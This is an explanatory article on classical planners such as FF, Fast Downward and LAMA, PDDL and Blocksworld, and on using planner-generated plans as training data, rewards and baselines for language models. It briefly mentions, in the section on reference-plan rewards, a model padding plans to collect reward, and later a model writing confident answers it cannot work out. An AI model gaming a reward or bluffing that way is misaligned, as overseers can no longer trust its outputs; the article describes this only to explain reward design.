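# Classical planners such as FF and Fast Downward as a source of training plans for language models

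## Planning problems, planners and their three uses in training

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from one situation to another. A classical planner is a program that does this on the assumption that it has a complete description of the start, that every action has one certain outcome, and that nothing changes unless an action changes it. Two of the best known are FF, which Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel published in 2001, and Fast Downward, which Malte Helmert described in 2006. Both search through possible sequences of actions, guided by an estimate of how far each state is from the goal. In recent years researchers have run such planners on thousands of problems and trained language models on the solutions, hoping the models will write plans without the help of a search program.

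### A problem with three blocks

The field's standard toy problem is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks around a table one at a time. In *PDDL Generators*, Seipp, Torralba and Hoffmann tentatively trace it to Terry Winograd's 1972 PhD thesis. In an example with three blocks, A starts on B, B and C start on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is a single tower with C on B and A on C.

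```
start:   A            goal:   A
         B   C                C
                              B
```

Planners read such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues designed in 1998 so that every entrant in the first International Planning Competition could use the same input. A PDDL description has two parts. The domain, which all Blocksworld problems share, defines which facts can hold and which actions exist. The problem instance lists the objects, the start state and the goal. Here the start state is `(on A B)`, `(ontable B)`, `(ontable C)`, `(clear A)`, `(clear C)` and `(handempty)`, where "clear" means that nothing is on top of the block. The goal is `(on C B)` and `(on A C)`.

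The domain file *4 Op-blocks world* has four actions. Two of them, pick-up and put-down, take a block from the table and return it there; unstack and stack do the same with another block in place of the table. With longer variable names than in the file, unstack looks like this:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters   (?top ?below)
  :precondition (and (on ?top ?below) (clear ?top) (handempty))
  :effect       (and (holding ?top) (clear ?below)
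                     (not (on ?top ?below))
                     (not (clear ?top)) (not (handempty))))
```

The preconditions are the facts that must hold before the action. The effects add some facts and, where "not" appears, delete others. Everything else stays as it was. A plan for the instance takes six steps:

```
1. (unstack A B)
2. (put-down A)
3. (pick-up C)
4. (stack C B)
5. (pick-up A)
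6. (stack A C)
```

No shorter plan exists. The hand must move A off B before it can put C there. It holds one block at a time, so it must put A down before it can pick up C. A has to go on the table, because with A on top, C would not be clear and the hand could not pick it up.

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) gives the general definition of a planning problem. A domain is a set of states S, a set of actions A and a function δ, where δ(s, a) is the state that action a produces in state s. A problem adds a start state s₀ and a set G of goal states. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ such that sᵢ = δ(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) at every step and sₙ is in G.

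Language models often write sequences that fail part of this definition, so finer terms are useful. A plan is *executable* if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes. It is *valid* if it is executable and the goal holds at the end. Steps 1 and 2 on their own are executable but not valid. A plan that opens with `(pick-up A)` is not executable, because A is on B and not on the table. Adding a needless `(pick-up A)` and `(put-down A)` after step 2 gives an eight-step plan that is still valid. An *optimal* planner guarantees a plan of lowest cost, which here means the fewest actions. A *satisficing* planner returns any valid plan it can find.

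### Checking a plan and finding one

A validator is a program that checks a plan one action at a time, beginning with the list of facts that are true at the start. For each action, it confirms that the preconditions are in the list, removes the facts the action deletes, and inserts the facts it adds. After the last action, it checks that the list contains the goal facts. The usual validator is VAL, which Howey and Long (2003) describe in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*. They could write it because the third planning competition had settled what PDDL2.1 means, and therefore what counts as a valid plan. VAL does no search, so it can only check plans it is given.

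Finding a plan means choosing among sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows quickly with the size of the problem. So does the number of states: three blocks allow 22 (13 with the hand empty and 9 with a block in it), while ten blocks allow about 105 million. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. (STRIPS is the plain style of action shown above, with facts to require, add and delete.) PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. No polynomial-time algorithm for classical planning therefore exists unless P = PSPACE, which few computer scientists expect, as Helmert and Röger (2025) point out in *Computational Complexity of Planning*.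 The same holds for deciding whether a plan exists within a given cost, the question behind optimal planning. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, recall that the problem stays PSPACE-complete even with at most two preconditions per action. These results apply to actions with the objects already filled in. When actions contain variables, as in PDDL, the general problem is EXPSPACE-complete.

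Part of the difficulty is that plans can be very long. The Tower of Hanoi with n discs needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so even a validator that checks each step quickly would take exponentially long to check the whole plan. Checking a plan is easy only relative to the plan's length.

These are worst cases over all domains, and Blocksworld is much easier. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, count each transfer of a block as one move and show that a plan can always be found by putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. For m blocks, this takes at most 2m moves. A slightly better procedure moves a block straight to its final place whenever it can, and never needs more than twice the optimal number of moves. Finding the *shortest* plan, however, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked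 in polynomial time. Gupta and Nau attribute the difficulty to deadlocks, in which blocks are in each other's way or their own. Block A in the earlier example is a small case, because it starts above B and must end above B but has to move away in between. A single such block leaves the planner no choice, but when many deadlocks overlap, it has to choose which blocks to set aside so that the fewest extra moves resolve them all.

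A language model that writes valid Blocksworld plans may have learned a procedure that fits in one sentence. If it produced the shortest plans on large instances, that would be stronger evidence of something like search.

### Fine-tuning on plans

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Pre-training sets the weights using huge amounts of general text. Supervised fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, each pairing an input with the desired output. For the instance above, the input would be the Blocksworld rules with the start state and goal, and the output would be the six actions. The training program checks how much probability the model gave to each correct token and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it.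 In symbols, it minimises

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the problem text and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the plan. After many thousands of examples, the researcher gives the model a new problem and lets it write, token by token.

The training setup varies between papers. *Achieving Scalable Robot Autonomy via neurosymbolic planning using lightweight local LLM* (Attolino, Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni, 2025) stores the domain as an instruction, the problem as input and the plan as expected output. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), each example consists of a goal, a start state and a list of actions. The loss is summed over the entire sequence, so the model is also trained to predict the problem text.

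The formula has no term for preconditions or goals. Attolino and colleagues acknowledge that training optimises linguistic coherence and that they use fluency as a proxy for logical soundness. Changing `(stack A C)` to `(stack A B)` in step 6 alters only one letter, but the plan then fails.

### Teacher, reward, yardstick

So far the planner has been a teacher. Its output, the reference plan, is the text that the model learns to reproduce.

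A planner can also supply part of a reward. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same problem, a program scores each, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. One way to score a plan is to compare it with a reference plan. *RoboGPT-R1* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for household robot tasks. Its reward is k/n, where n is the length of the reference plan and k is the length of the longest series of actions that both plans contain in the same order, even with other actions in between. The score takes order into account because naive matching lets a model collect reward by adding actions until some happen to match. The first-stage training data came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, but the formula works equally well with a classical planner's plan as the reference.

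Resemblance to a reference plan is a better signal than token overlap, but it does not show that a plan is valid. In the three-block example, a plan that omits step 2 still scores 5/6, although it fails at once because the hand is still holding A when it reaches for C. The padded eight-step plan scores 6/6.

Pisano and Navigli get a finer reward by rerunning the planner from each state along the way. They set Fast Downward to its optimal mode and grade each action: 0 if it is not executable, 0.25 if it makes the goal unreachable, 0.5 if the best continuation has to return to an earlier state, 0.75 if it is merely suboptimal, and 1 if it belongs to an optimal plan. At the start of the three-block instance, `(pick-up A)` would get 0, `(unstack A B)` would get 1, and `(pick-up C)` would get 0.5 because the best next action is to put C back down. They graded 984,974 steps from 14,714 problems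 and used them to train process reward models, which score the individual steps of another model's reasoning. Adding the planning data to existing training sets raised scores on ProcessBench, a test of spotting errors in mathematical reasoning, by a relative 13.4% on average. Most of that average comes from one weak model, which rose from 30.4 to 44.0, while the strongest model rose from 73.5 to 73.6.

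A planner can also serve as a baseline. In this role it takes no part in training, and researchers compare its results on the test problems with the model's. Attolino and colleagues did this with Probe, a satisficing planner that had also produced their training plans. Probe solved every test problem, in 3.6 seconds on average, while their best single-domain model wrote valid plans for 66.1% and took about 65 seconds per plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison with much stronger models.

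A validator is a separate program from a planner. VAL can filter a planner's output, measure a model's success rate or provide a reward by itself. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) uses it for all three. A validator reward needs no reference plan, so it would correctly accept the eight-step plan and reject the five-step one.

### Why use the planner's plans, and why do without the planner

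Planners' plans make good training data because they are correct, and a validator can confirm it. They also take little labour or compute to produce. Pisano and Navigli contrast their method with hand labelling and with repeated sampling from a large language model, since theirs runs offline on ordinary processors and can handle as many problems in parallel as there are machines. The supply of problems is almost unlimited because Seipp and colleagues offer instance generators for about sixty domains. Difficulty is adjustable too. For example, the Blocksworld generator lets the user set the number of blocks, up to 200 by default.

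Planners can solve training problems with little computation only up to a certain problem size. Belcamino and colleagues note that solving every training problem takes more computation as difficulty grows, and accounts for most of the computation used to make the dataset. Pisano and Navigli kept their problems well below that size, with optimal plans averaging about eight steps, mainly because longer plans are too hard for the models to learn from.

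There are several reasons to want a model that plans alone. People state tasks in ordinary language, and a planner cannot start until someone has turned the task into PDDL. In a kitchen or a warehouse, there may be no formal model at run time. Attolino and colleagues also wanted to reduce delay, because they work on robots that cooperate with people, and a long wait before the robot first moves is a nuisance. A language model outputs its plan one action at a time, so they estimate that the robot could begin after about 1.6 seconds instead of waiting for Probe to finish. However, it would begin without knowing whether the rest of the plan is valid, and about a third of the time it would not be. They also wanted a small model on local hardware, after OpenAI withdrew the version of GPT-3 that an earlier system depended on. That is a good reason to prefer a local model to a rented one, but hardly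 a reason to prefer it to a planner, which runs on the same computer without a graphics card.

In both of these experiments, the model received the domain and problem in PDDL, the same input that a planner needs. They test whether a model can learn to plan, but not in the situation where that would be most useful, when the problem isn't already written in PDDL. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer with a dataset that pairs each PDDL problem with an English description, but the descriptions are generated from fixed templates and seldom resemble how people talk.

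### From generator to test set

Attolino and colleagues built a pipeline called Gideon, and Belcamino and colleagues reused it on a larger scale. Its steps are typical.

An instance generator first writes random problems. Many would be unsolvable if they were completely random, so a configuration file fixes what must stay constant and sets probabilities for the rest. In one robot domain, either both grippers or neither must hold the object, because a start state with only one gripper attached has no solution. The Blocksworld generator can be simpler. It draws two random arrangements, uses one as the start, and keeps only the "on" facts of the other as the goal.

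A planner then solves each problem. Gideon used Probe, but any planner will work with a little adaptation. If the planner runs out of time, the pipeline discards the problem and generates another until it reaches its quota. This biases the dataset towards problems that the chosen planner can solve in time. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* kept only about 460,000 of its roughly 1.7 million problems after a syntax check and a run of Fast Downward under a fixed budget.

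Next, VAL checks every plan, reformatted if necessary. This catches planner bugs and ensures that the model learns to write plans in the notation that VAL will later accept from it.

The pipeline then removes duplicates, since a model could solve a test problem from memory if it also appeared in the training data. Three blocks allow only 169 possible pairs of start and goal arrangements, 13 of which need no action, so small problems soon repeat. Checking for identical text would still miss problems that differ only in the names of the blocks.

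The last step is to split the data into training and test sets. Belcamino and colleagues generated 40,000 combinations of domain, problem and plan, 4,000 from each of ten competition domains. They used four fifths for training and the rest to monitor it. For an in-distribution test, they made 1,000 new problems, drawn the same way from the same ten domains. For an out-of-distribution test, they made 500 problems from two domains absent from training, Rover and Briefcase. Other out-of-distribution tests keep the domain but enlarge the problems, lengthen the plans or rename the symbols. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) describes a split into two training sets, one for each phase of training, and a test set, with deliberately wrong plans added to the first training set.

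## How FF and Fast Downward find plans, and what they give a trainer

The plan a planner returns for a PDDL problem depends on how it searches. Some search settings return a shortest plan, others return a plan with detours, and some fail on problems that have a solution. A training set built from planner output may therefore contain plans with unnecessary steps or lack examples of some solvable problems.

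FF and Fast Downward both search forward from the start state, applying actions whose preconditions hold and continuing from the resulting states. A heuristic, h(s), guides the search by estimating the distance from state s to the goal. Most of the ingenuity in both planners is in computing h(s) from the PDDL alone, without domain-specific advice about things like blocks or trucks.

### Ignoring the deletions

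In *The FF Planning System* (2001), Hoffmann and Nebel take the estimate from an easier version of the problem. They remove the delete effects of every action, which is called *delete relaxation*, so facts that become true stay true. For example, after `(unstack A B)`, the hand holds A but is also still empty, and A is still on B. A sequence of actions that reaches the goal under these rules is a *relaxed plan*. Because no action can undo progress, FF can find a relaxed plan in polynomial time without backtracking. Finding the *shortest* relaxed plan is still NP-hard, so FF accepts whichever one its procedure returns.

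The procedure first works forward in layers. Layer 0 contains the facts of the current state, and each later layer adds whatever the available actions can add, until all the goals have appeared. For the three-block problem of the previous section, with A on B at the start and a goal tower of A on C on B, two rounds are enough:

```
layer 0:      on A B, ontable B, ontable C,
              clear A, clear C, handempty
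  actions:    unstack A B, pick-up C
layer 1 adds: holding A, clear B, holding C
  actions:    stack C B, stack A C, and others
layer 2 adds: on C B, on A C, and others
```

FF then works backward from the goals. For each goal, it picks an action that adds it, and that action's preconditions become new subgoals. Here `(stack C B)` and `(stack A C)` achieve the two goals. They require the hand to hold C, the hand to hold A, and B to be clear. `(pick-up C)` achieves the first of these and `(unstack A B)` achieves the other two. The relaxed plan has four actions, so h = 4, while the real plan has six. The relaxed plan doesn't need to put A down and pick it up again, because the hand still counts as empty while it holds A.

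HSP, an earlier planner, uses the same relaxation but estimates each goal separately and adds the estimates. It would count `(unstack A B)` twice and get 5, which is closer to the true value here. Hoffmann and Nebel still preferred low estimates because their search worked best with them.

The relaxed plan also narrows the choice of next action. FF calls an applicable action *helpful* if it adds at least one of the subgoals in layer 1, and its first search ignores all other actions. This excludes a much larger share of actions in some problems than in others. On one large job-scheduling problem, FF looked at 637 states with a total of 523,030 successors, of which only 7,663 came from helpful actions. In the card game Freecell, about 70% of the available actions counted as helpful.

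### The search on three blocks

Ordinary hill-climbing moves to the best neighbouring state and gets stuck when no neighbour is better. FF uses a variant, *enforced hill-climbing*. From the current state, it runs a breadth-first search, checking all states one step away, then two steps away, and so on, until it finds one with a strictly lower estimate. It adds the path to that state to the plan, moves there, and never backtracks. The search ends when the estimate reaches 0.

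The start state has an estimate of 4. Picking up C leaves the estimate at 4. Unstacking A lowers it to 3, with the relaxed plan `(stack A C)`, `(pick-up C)`, `(stack C B)`. The first of these actions achieves a goal and also frees the hand to pick up C. When FF selects an action, it marks everything the action adds as achieved, so the plan needs no separate action to empty the hand.

FF moves to the state with A in the hand and now needs an estimate below 3. These are the new states it could meet, with their true distances from the goal for comparison:

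| Steps ahead | State | Estimate | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A back on B (the start) | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | A on C | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | A on the table | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | C in hand, A and B on the table | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | C in hand, A on B | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | B in hand, A and C on the table | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | B in hand, A on C | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | C on B, A on the table | 2 | 2 |

No state one or two steps away has an estimate below 3. Restricting the search to helpful actions removes only the two states with B in the hand. The search first reaches a state with an estimate of 2 at the third step, and FF then adds three actions to the plan at once: put A down, pick up C, stack C on B. Picking A up again lowers the estimate to 1, and stacking it on C lowers it to 0, which completes the six-step plan.

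The estimate for "A on C" is misleading. One of the two goals is already true there, so the estimate is lower than for the correct move, "A on the table", even though "A on C" is two steps further from the goal. A different tie-break would have put it in the plan. Suppose FF, with A in the hand, had chosen `(put-down A)` to free the hand and then still needed `(stack A C)` for the goal. The estimate after unstacking A would have been 4, no better than at the start, so the search would have looked one step further, found "A on C" at 3, and committed to it. FF would then have had to take A off C again, and its plan would have had eight steps instead of six. A validator would accept either plan as a training target.

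The full FF system has two more techniques that prevent this detour. One discards a state if a goal has just become true there but the relaxed plan from that state would undo it, as happens with "A on C". The other is a *goal agenda*, which tries to put the goals in order before the search begins. If "C on B" comes first, FF searches for that goal alone, and the estimates fall from 3 to 2, 1 and 0 without taking A's final position into account. Both techniques are rules of thumb, and either can rule out every solution to a problem.

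### When hill-climbing fails

Enforced hill-climbing never takes back an action, so it can reach a *dead end*, a state from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal. Blocksworld has no dead ends, since the hand can always undo what it did, but Freecell and transport problems with limited fuel have many. Hoffmann and Nebel prove that plain enforced hill-climbing always succeeds on a problem without dead ends. They also prove that deciding whether a problem has any is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself, so FF doesn't check. It runs the quick search first and, if that fails, starts again from the initial state with *greedy best-first search*. This keeps a list of every state it has generated but not yet explored, and always explores the one with the lowest estimate next. It can back out of a dead end, and given enough time and memory it will find a plan if one exists.

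At the planning competition of 2000, FF was the only planner to solve any Freecell problems of real-world size, and it solved four out of five. In Blocksworld, it solved one 50-block problem in 1.27 seconds, while another planner, System-R, took 892 seconds. But FF solved only about two thirds of the Blocksworld set, and System-R solved all of it. Hoffmann and Nebel suspect that the agenda caused FF's failures. While working on early goals, FF puts blocks on towers that it must later take apart, and if it does this too often, it cannot recover. A Blocksworld dataset made with FF would therefore tend to lack the problems that require the most foresight, those in which the towers get in each other's way.

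FF's plans are usually somewhat longer than necessary. In comparisons with optimal planners, they averaged 116% of the optimal length in job scheduling, with a worst case of 175%, and 111% in an elevator domain. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (Hoffmann, 2003) extends the method to quantities such as fuel by ignoring decreases, just as FF ignores deletions.

### Fast Downward

Delete relaxation discards information about where things are. After a truck drives from the depot to a shop, it counts as being in both places, so the relaxed plan needs no action to drive it back. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2006) starts from a different description of the problem that makes it easier to keep this information.

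PDDL describes a state with facts that are either true or false. Fast Downward first translates these into variables with several values by finding groups of facts that exclude one another and replacing each group with a single variable. In Blocksworld, for example, block B has A, C or nothing on top of it, or it is in the hand. The three-block problem has 16 facts, which allow 65,536 combinations. Helmert's typical encoding has one variable for the hand and two for each block, which allow 1,024. Only 22 of these can occur, but the translation has already removed most of the impossible combinations.

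For each variable, the planner then builds a graph of how its value can change and under what conditions. For example, a parcel can go from "at A" to "in the truck" if the truck is at A. Another graph, the *causal graph*, shows which variables depend on which others. A parcel's location depends on the trucks' locations, which don't depend on any other variable.

The *causal graph heuristic* estimates how many actions it takes to bring each goal variable to its goal value and adds up the results. Suppose a parcel has to go from A to B, the truck is at C, and every drive takes one action. Loading the parcel requires a drive to A, and unloading it requires another drive from A to B. With the loading and unloading actions, the estimate is 4. The computation goes from the goals down to the variables that depend on nothing, which is where the "Downward" in Fast Downward comes from. The heuristic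 handles each parcel separately, so it counts the same drives twice when two parcels share the truck.

This works well when dependencies run in one direction. If they form a loop, the heuristic has to ignore some preconditions to break it. Helmert calls Blocksworld nearly a worst case because the hand and every block depend on each other, so breaking the loops always loses a lot of information. He adds that planners based on delete relaxation have similar trouble with Blocksworld.

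The search is greedy best-first search with three additions. The first, *deferred evaluation*, reduces the number of estimates the planner computes, which take up much of the running time. The planner adds each new state to the list with its parent's estimate, and computes the state's own estimate only if it later takes that state off the list. On one satellite-scheduling problem, Fast Downward put 107 million states into the list but computed estimates for only 67,597.

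Fast Downward's *preferred operators* are a milder form of FF's helpful actions ("operator" is another word for action). FF's first search ignores all actions that aren't helpful. Fast Downward keeps one list of all the states it could explore next and a second list of only those that preferred operators lead to, and it alternates between them. It usually reaches promising states much earlier this way, and can still explore the rest.

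The third addition is to use several heuristics at once. One heuristic may guide the search well except in one part of a problem, where it gives many states the same value, and another may fail in a different part. Fast Downward can keep a separate list of states for each heuristic and take states from the lists in turn, without combining the heuristics' values. When it uses the causal graph and FF heuristics with preferred operators for both, it keeps four lists. Fast Downward won the 2004 competition for planners that need not find optimal plans.

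### Shortest plans and merely valid ones

In 2024 José María Bernad, a master's student, ran Fast Downward as his assignment instructed and got a plan that was far from optimal. He asked the planner's mailing list what use such a planner was in the real world. Florian Pommerening replied that the result depended on the configuration. Fast Downward has configurations that guarantee optimal plans, but they can't handle problems as large as the FF configuration can.

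The usual way to get optimal plans is A* search. It always explores the state s with the lowest g(s) + h(s), where g(s) is the cost of getting to s and the heuristic h(s) estimates the cost of reaching a goal from s. The heuristic must be *admissible*, meaning it never exceeds the true remaining cost. When A* takes a goal state from its list of states to explore, no state left on the list can lead to a lower-cost plan.

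FF's heuristic is not admissible, because the relaxed plan it finds may be longer than the shortest real plan. In the three-block problem, for example, the goal is three actions away when C is in the hand and the other two blocks are on the table. If FF uses `(put-down C)` to free the hand and then `(stack C B)` for the goal when it extracts the relaxed plan, that plan has four actions.

In *Landmarks, Critical Paths and Abstractions* (2009), Helmert and Domshlak introduced LM-cut, an admissible heuristic that Pommerening recommends as a starting point. Their short description of the planner, *LM-Cut* (2011), gives the steps. The program finds a set of actions such that every relaxed plan must use at least one of them. It adds the cost of the cheapest action in the set to the estimate, subtracts that cost from every action in the set, and looks for another such set. It stops when it can solve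 the relaxed problem with actions that now cost nothing. Since no cost is counted twice, the total cannot exceed the cost of the cheapest relaxed plan, which cannot exceed the cost of the cheapest real plan.

At the start of the three-block problem, each set contains one action: `(stack C B)`, `(stack A C)`, `(pick-up C)` and `(unstack A B)`. The estimate is 4, the same as FF's. A* has to find the six-step plan and also rule out anything shorter, so it has to explore all four states with a g + h below 6: the start, A in the hand, C in the hand with A still on B, and A on C. The last two are not part of the plan.

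On larger problems, this extra work takes up most of the running time. For one nine-block problem with an optimal plan of 30 steps, LM-cut's first estimate was 16, and A* explored 13,162 states in 13.65 seconds. Another nine-block problem took 0.67 seconds. The largest Blocksworld problems A* solved with LM-cut had 14 blocks, and one of them took almost 13 minutes. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, A* with LM-cut solved 28 of 35 Blocksworld problems and 450 of the 865 problems across all the domains tested, compared with 273 of the 865 without a heuristic. These figures are from 2009. Computers are faster now, but running time still grows with problem size.

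The contrast is sharpest in Gripper, where a robot carries balls from one room to another. FF finds an optimal plan for the largest problem in the 1998 competition set in 0.16 seconds, while A* with LM-cut solved only 6 of the 20 problems when given half an hour for each. FF's plan is as short as the one A* would eventually return, but FF's search does not prove this.

LAMA, a well-known planner described in *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010), is built on top of Fast Downward. The 2011 competition version was reimplemented inside the current framework, according to a description of that version. LAMA combines FF's heuristic with *landmarks*, facts that must be true at some point in every plan. For example, a parcel has to be at the airport before it can get to another city. LAMA counts how many landmarks are still ahead. Finding all of them is as hard as planning, so it looks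 only for those that are easy to detect. In the three-block problem, "A is on the table" is a landmark, but a test based on delete relaxation misses it because the relaxed plan never puts A down.

LAMA first runs a greedy search to find any plan at all. It then looks for lower-cost plans with a series of weighted A* searches, which order states by g + w·h. A larger w favours states that appear closer to the goal, and a smaller w gives plan cost more influence. After each improvement, LAMA lowers w and restarts from the initial state, because the states left over from the previous search lie mostly near the end of the old plan, and a bad plan often goes wrong at the beginning. LAMA continues until it runs out of time or exhausts the search space, and only exhausting the space would prove that no lower-cost plan exists.

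A "Fast Downward plan" may be a shortest plan or just the first one a greedy search found. With LAMA, the plan also depends on the time limit and the speed of the machine, so two research groups can run it on the same problems and get different training targets. If a paper says its plans come from Fast Downward but doesn't name the configuration, readers can't tell whether its model learned from optimal plans. Pisano and Navigli do name the mode, since their grades for single actions would make no sense without the true optimum.

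### What a trainer can collect

A planner usually outputs a plan, but it computes much more while finding one, and some of that can also serve as training data.

| Output | Where it comes from | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Any successful search | It may contain detours |
| Cost | Sum of the costs of the plan's actions | Equals plan length only if every action costs 1 |
| Guarantee of optimality | A* with an admissible heuristic | The trainer has to infer it from the configuration |
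| Heuristic values | Every state the planner evaluates | They are estimates, and different heuristics disagree |
| Search trace | A log of the states explored, in order | It can be thousands of times longer than the plan |
| Report of unsolvability | A complete search that finds nothing, or a sound test for dead ends | A timeout is no evidence of it |

A*'s guarantee of optimality rests on an argument about the algorithm and on trust in the code. A* does not print a proof that someone else could check. In a 2013 discussion on the Fast Downward issue tracker, Helmert wrote that the planner should at least signal whether a returned plan is guaranteed to be optimal. The developers closed the issue in 2021 with no plans to pursue it.

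A trainer may want unsolvable problems to teach a model to answer that no plan exists. *Exit Codes*, a documentation page for a planner in the Fast Downward family, lists separate codes for a provably unsolvable problem, a search that ended without a solution, and a search that ran out of memory or time. Only the first justifies the label "unsolvable". Enforced hill-climbing, for instance, can fail even when a plan exists. The causal graph heuristic sometimes assigns an infinite estimate to a state from which the goal is reachable, so when every remaining state has an infinite estimate, Fast Downward runs a more reliable test before it reports failure.

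A script can also make the opposite mistake and throw away plans by treating every exit code other than 0 as a failure. The code of L2P, a library that connects language models to planners, includes exit codes for runs that found a plan and then ran out of time or memory. This can happen with a planner like LAMA, which keeps searching after it finds its first plan.

An ordinary training pair uses only the first row of the table. For the three-block problem, the target text is six lines long, and the second line is `(put-down A)`. FF's estimate for that move was 4, against 3 for putting A on C. The move got into the plan only because FF searched two steps further and found a state with a lower estimate. The text leaves out the alternative and the reason for rejecting it, and it doesn't show that the second action was a decision while the third was routine. *Searchformer*, covered in a later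 section, records the whole search, including the rejected moves.

Even the full record of FF's search contains only a list of states and a heuristic value for each. A person would explain that block A has to wait on the table because it belongs on top of C, and C is not in place yet. An explanation like that has to come from another source, such as a program that tests which preconditions an alternative would violate.

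### What limits the supply

The running times above limit the size of the problems a trainer can use, and the limit is lower if the plans must be optimal. In Blocksworld, A* with LM-cut found optimal plans for problems with up to 14 blocks, while FF, which doesn't guarantee optimal plans, sometimes solved problems with 50. A trainer who wants long plans therefore usually has to accept ones that may not be the shortest. The planner can also run out of memory, because it stores every state it has seen to avoid exploring it twice.

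When a planner reaches a dead end, a state from which the goal is unreachable, it backs up or starts again, and the plan it returns leaves out the failed attempt. A model trained on such plans is therefore trained only on states from which the goal is still reachable. The plans contain no examples of permanent mistakes, such as wasting a tank of fuel or blocking a card, so the model can't learn from them that some mistakes are permanent.

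The last limit is that both planners need a PDDL description and can't check whether it matches the real domain. If a kitchen domain omits the condition that the fridge must be open before the robot can take out the milk, the planner will leave out opening it, since that saves an action. VAL will accept the plan because it checks against the same faulty domain, and the model will learn to take out the milk without opening the fridge.

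## Why a language model may fail to reproduce a planner's plan

A language model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of plans may still write bad plans for new problems, even if the PDDL domain is accurate and VAL has accepted every training plan. There are at least four possible reasons. The model may be unable to do the computation that produced the plans. Small errors may build up as it writes. Training may push it towards one plan where many would work. It may also learn to write a confident answer whether or not it can work one out. These problems would cause different failures, so experiments can partly tell them apart.

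### A long search behind a short plan

A* explored 13,162 states to find the 30-step Blocksworld plan mentioned above. A model trained on that plan has to write the first action right after reading the problem. Most language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers, and writing a token takes one pass through those layers. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thinking into the Future* that a difficult token gets the same single pass as an easy one. At ten tokens per action, the whole plan takes about 300 passes. Each pass involves far more arithmetic than evaluating one state, but most of it happens in parallel, and the number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning can build on one another within a pass.

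Complexity theory suggests that a language model may fail to write valid plans for some problems. A model that writes a plan directly does work polynomial in the length of the problem and the plan. Deciding whether a problem has a plan of at most a given length is NP-complete if that length is polynomial in the size of the problem. So if one fixed model wrote a valid plan for every problem that has one of polynomial length, P would equal NP.

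The worst-case hardness of planning rules out very little in practice, because it concerns all possible domains and applies to any program that always finishes quickly. A typical training set covers perhaps ten domains, and some of those have simple general strategies. Gupta and Nau's strategy for Blocksworld, which first moves every block to the table, needs almost no look-ahead. Search that the plan doesn't show is therefore a better explanation for a model's failure to write optimal Blocksworld plans than for its failure to write valid ones. However, an optimal planner's plans don't demonstrate this simple strategy, because they leave blocks where they are whenever that saves a move.

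A model can also get more computation by writing more, but a model trained on plans alone does not write out the search behind them. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a two-layer transformer can carry out a full depth-first search of a graph if it writes down every move, including each backtrack. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) has similar proofs for several other search strategies, provided the input includes the record of the search so far.

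Additional layers let a transformer look ahead before each move. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, k layers give a lookahead of 1 + 2^(k−3) edges, so ten layers give 129. In that construction, however, the prompt lists every edge of the graph, and every node has its own coordinate inside the network. A PDDL prompt contains only the rules for generating the millions of states in a ten-block problem.

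Noci and colleagues tried giving difficult tokens more computation without generating extra text. At selected points, their network feeds its internal states back in for several more passes before it outputs a token. It did substantially better than ordinary next-token models on mazes and Sudoku. But each extra pass was also trained to predict one of the upcoming tokens, so the gain may not come from the extra computation alone.

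If hidden computation is the problem, errors should be more common at actions whose consequences come much later, and written reasoning should reduce these errors. Plan length alone should matter little, because some long plans, such as delivering fifty parcels one after another, require hardly any look-ahead.

### The first step is the hardest to learn

Next-token training may not produce the right computation, even if the network could represent it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows this with a small path-finding task. Several paths of equal length lead away from a start node, and only one ends at the goal. The prompt lists the edges in random order, then the start and the goal.

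```
      7  → 31 → 12
    /
  4 — 62 → 9  → 80        start: 4   goal: 80
    \
      23 → 18 → 46        answer: 4, 62, 9, 80
```

During training, the model predicts each token of the answer with all the correct earlier tokens in its input, which is called *teacher forcing*. Given 62, it can find 9 by looking up the only edge that leaves 62, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned this shortcut, it can learn only from the step from 4 to 62, which requires tracing the path back from 80. A procedure that traces most of the path correctly still ends at the wrong node, so it predicts this step no better than a guess would, and training has little partial progress to reinforce.

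They trained several networks on 200,000 such graphs, including GPT-2 Large and a Mamba model, which is not a transformer. The networks fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with d paths, they chose the right path about 1/d of the time, the rate expected by chance. When started on a random path, nearly all the networks followed it to the end, as expected if they had learned the shortcut. Training on the answer in reverse order, from goal to start, largely solved the problem, because every step is then a simple lookup.

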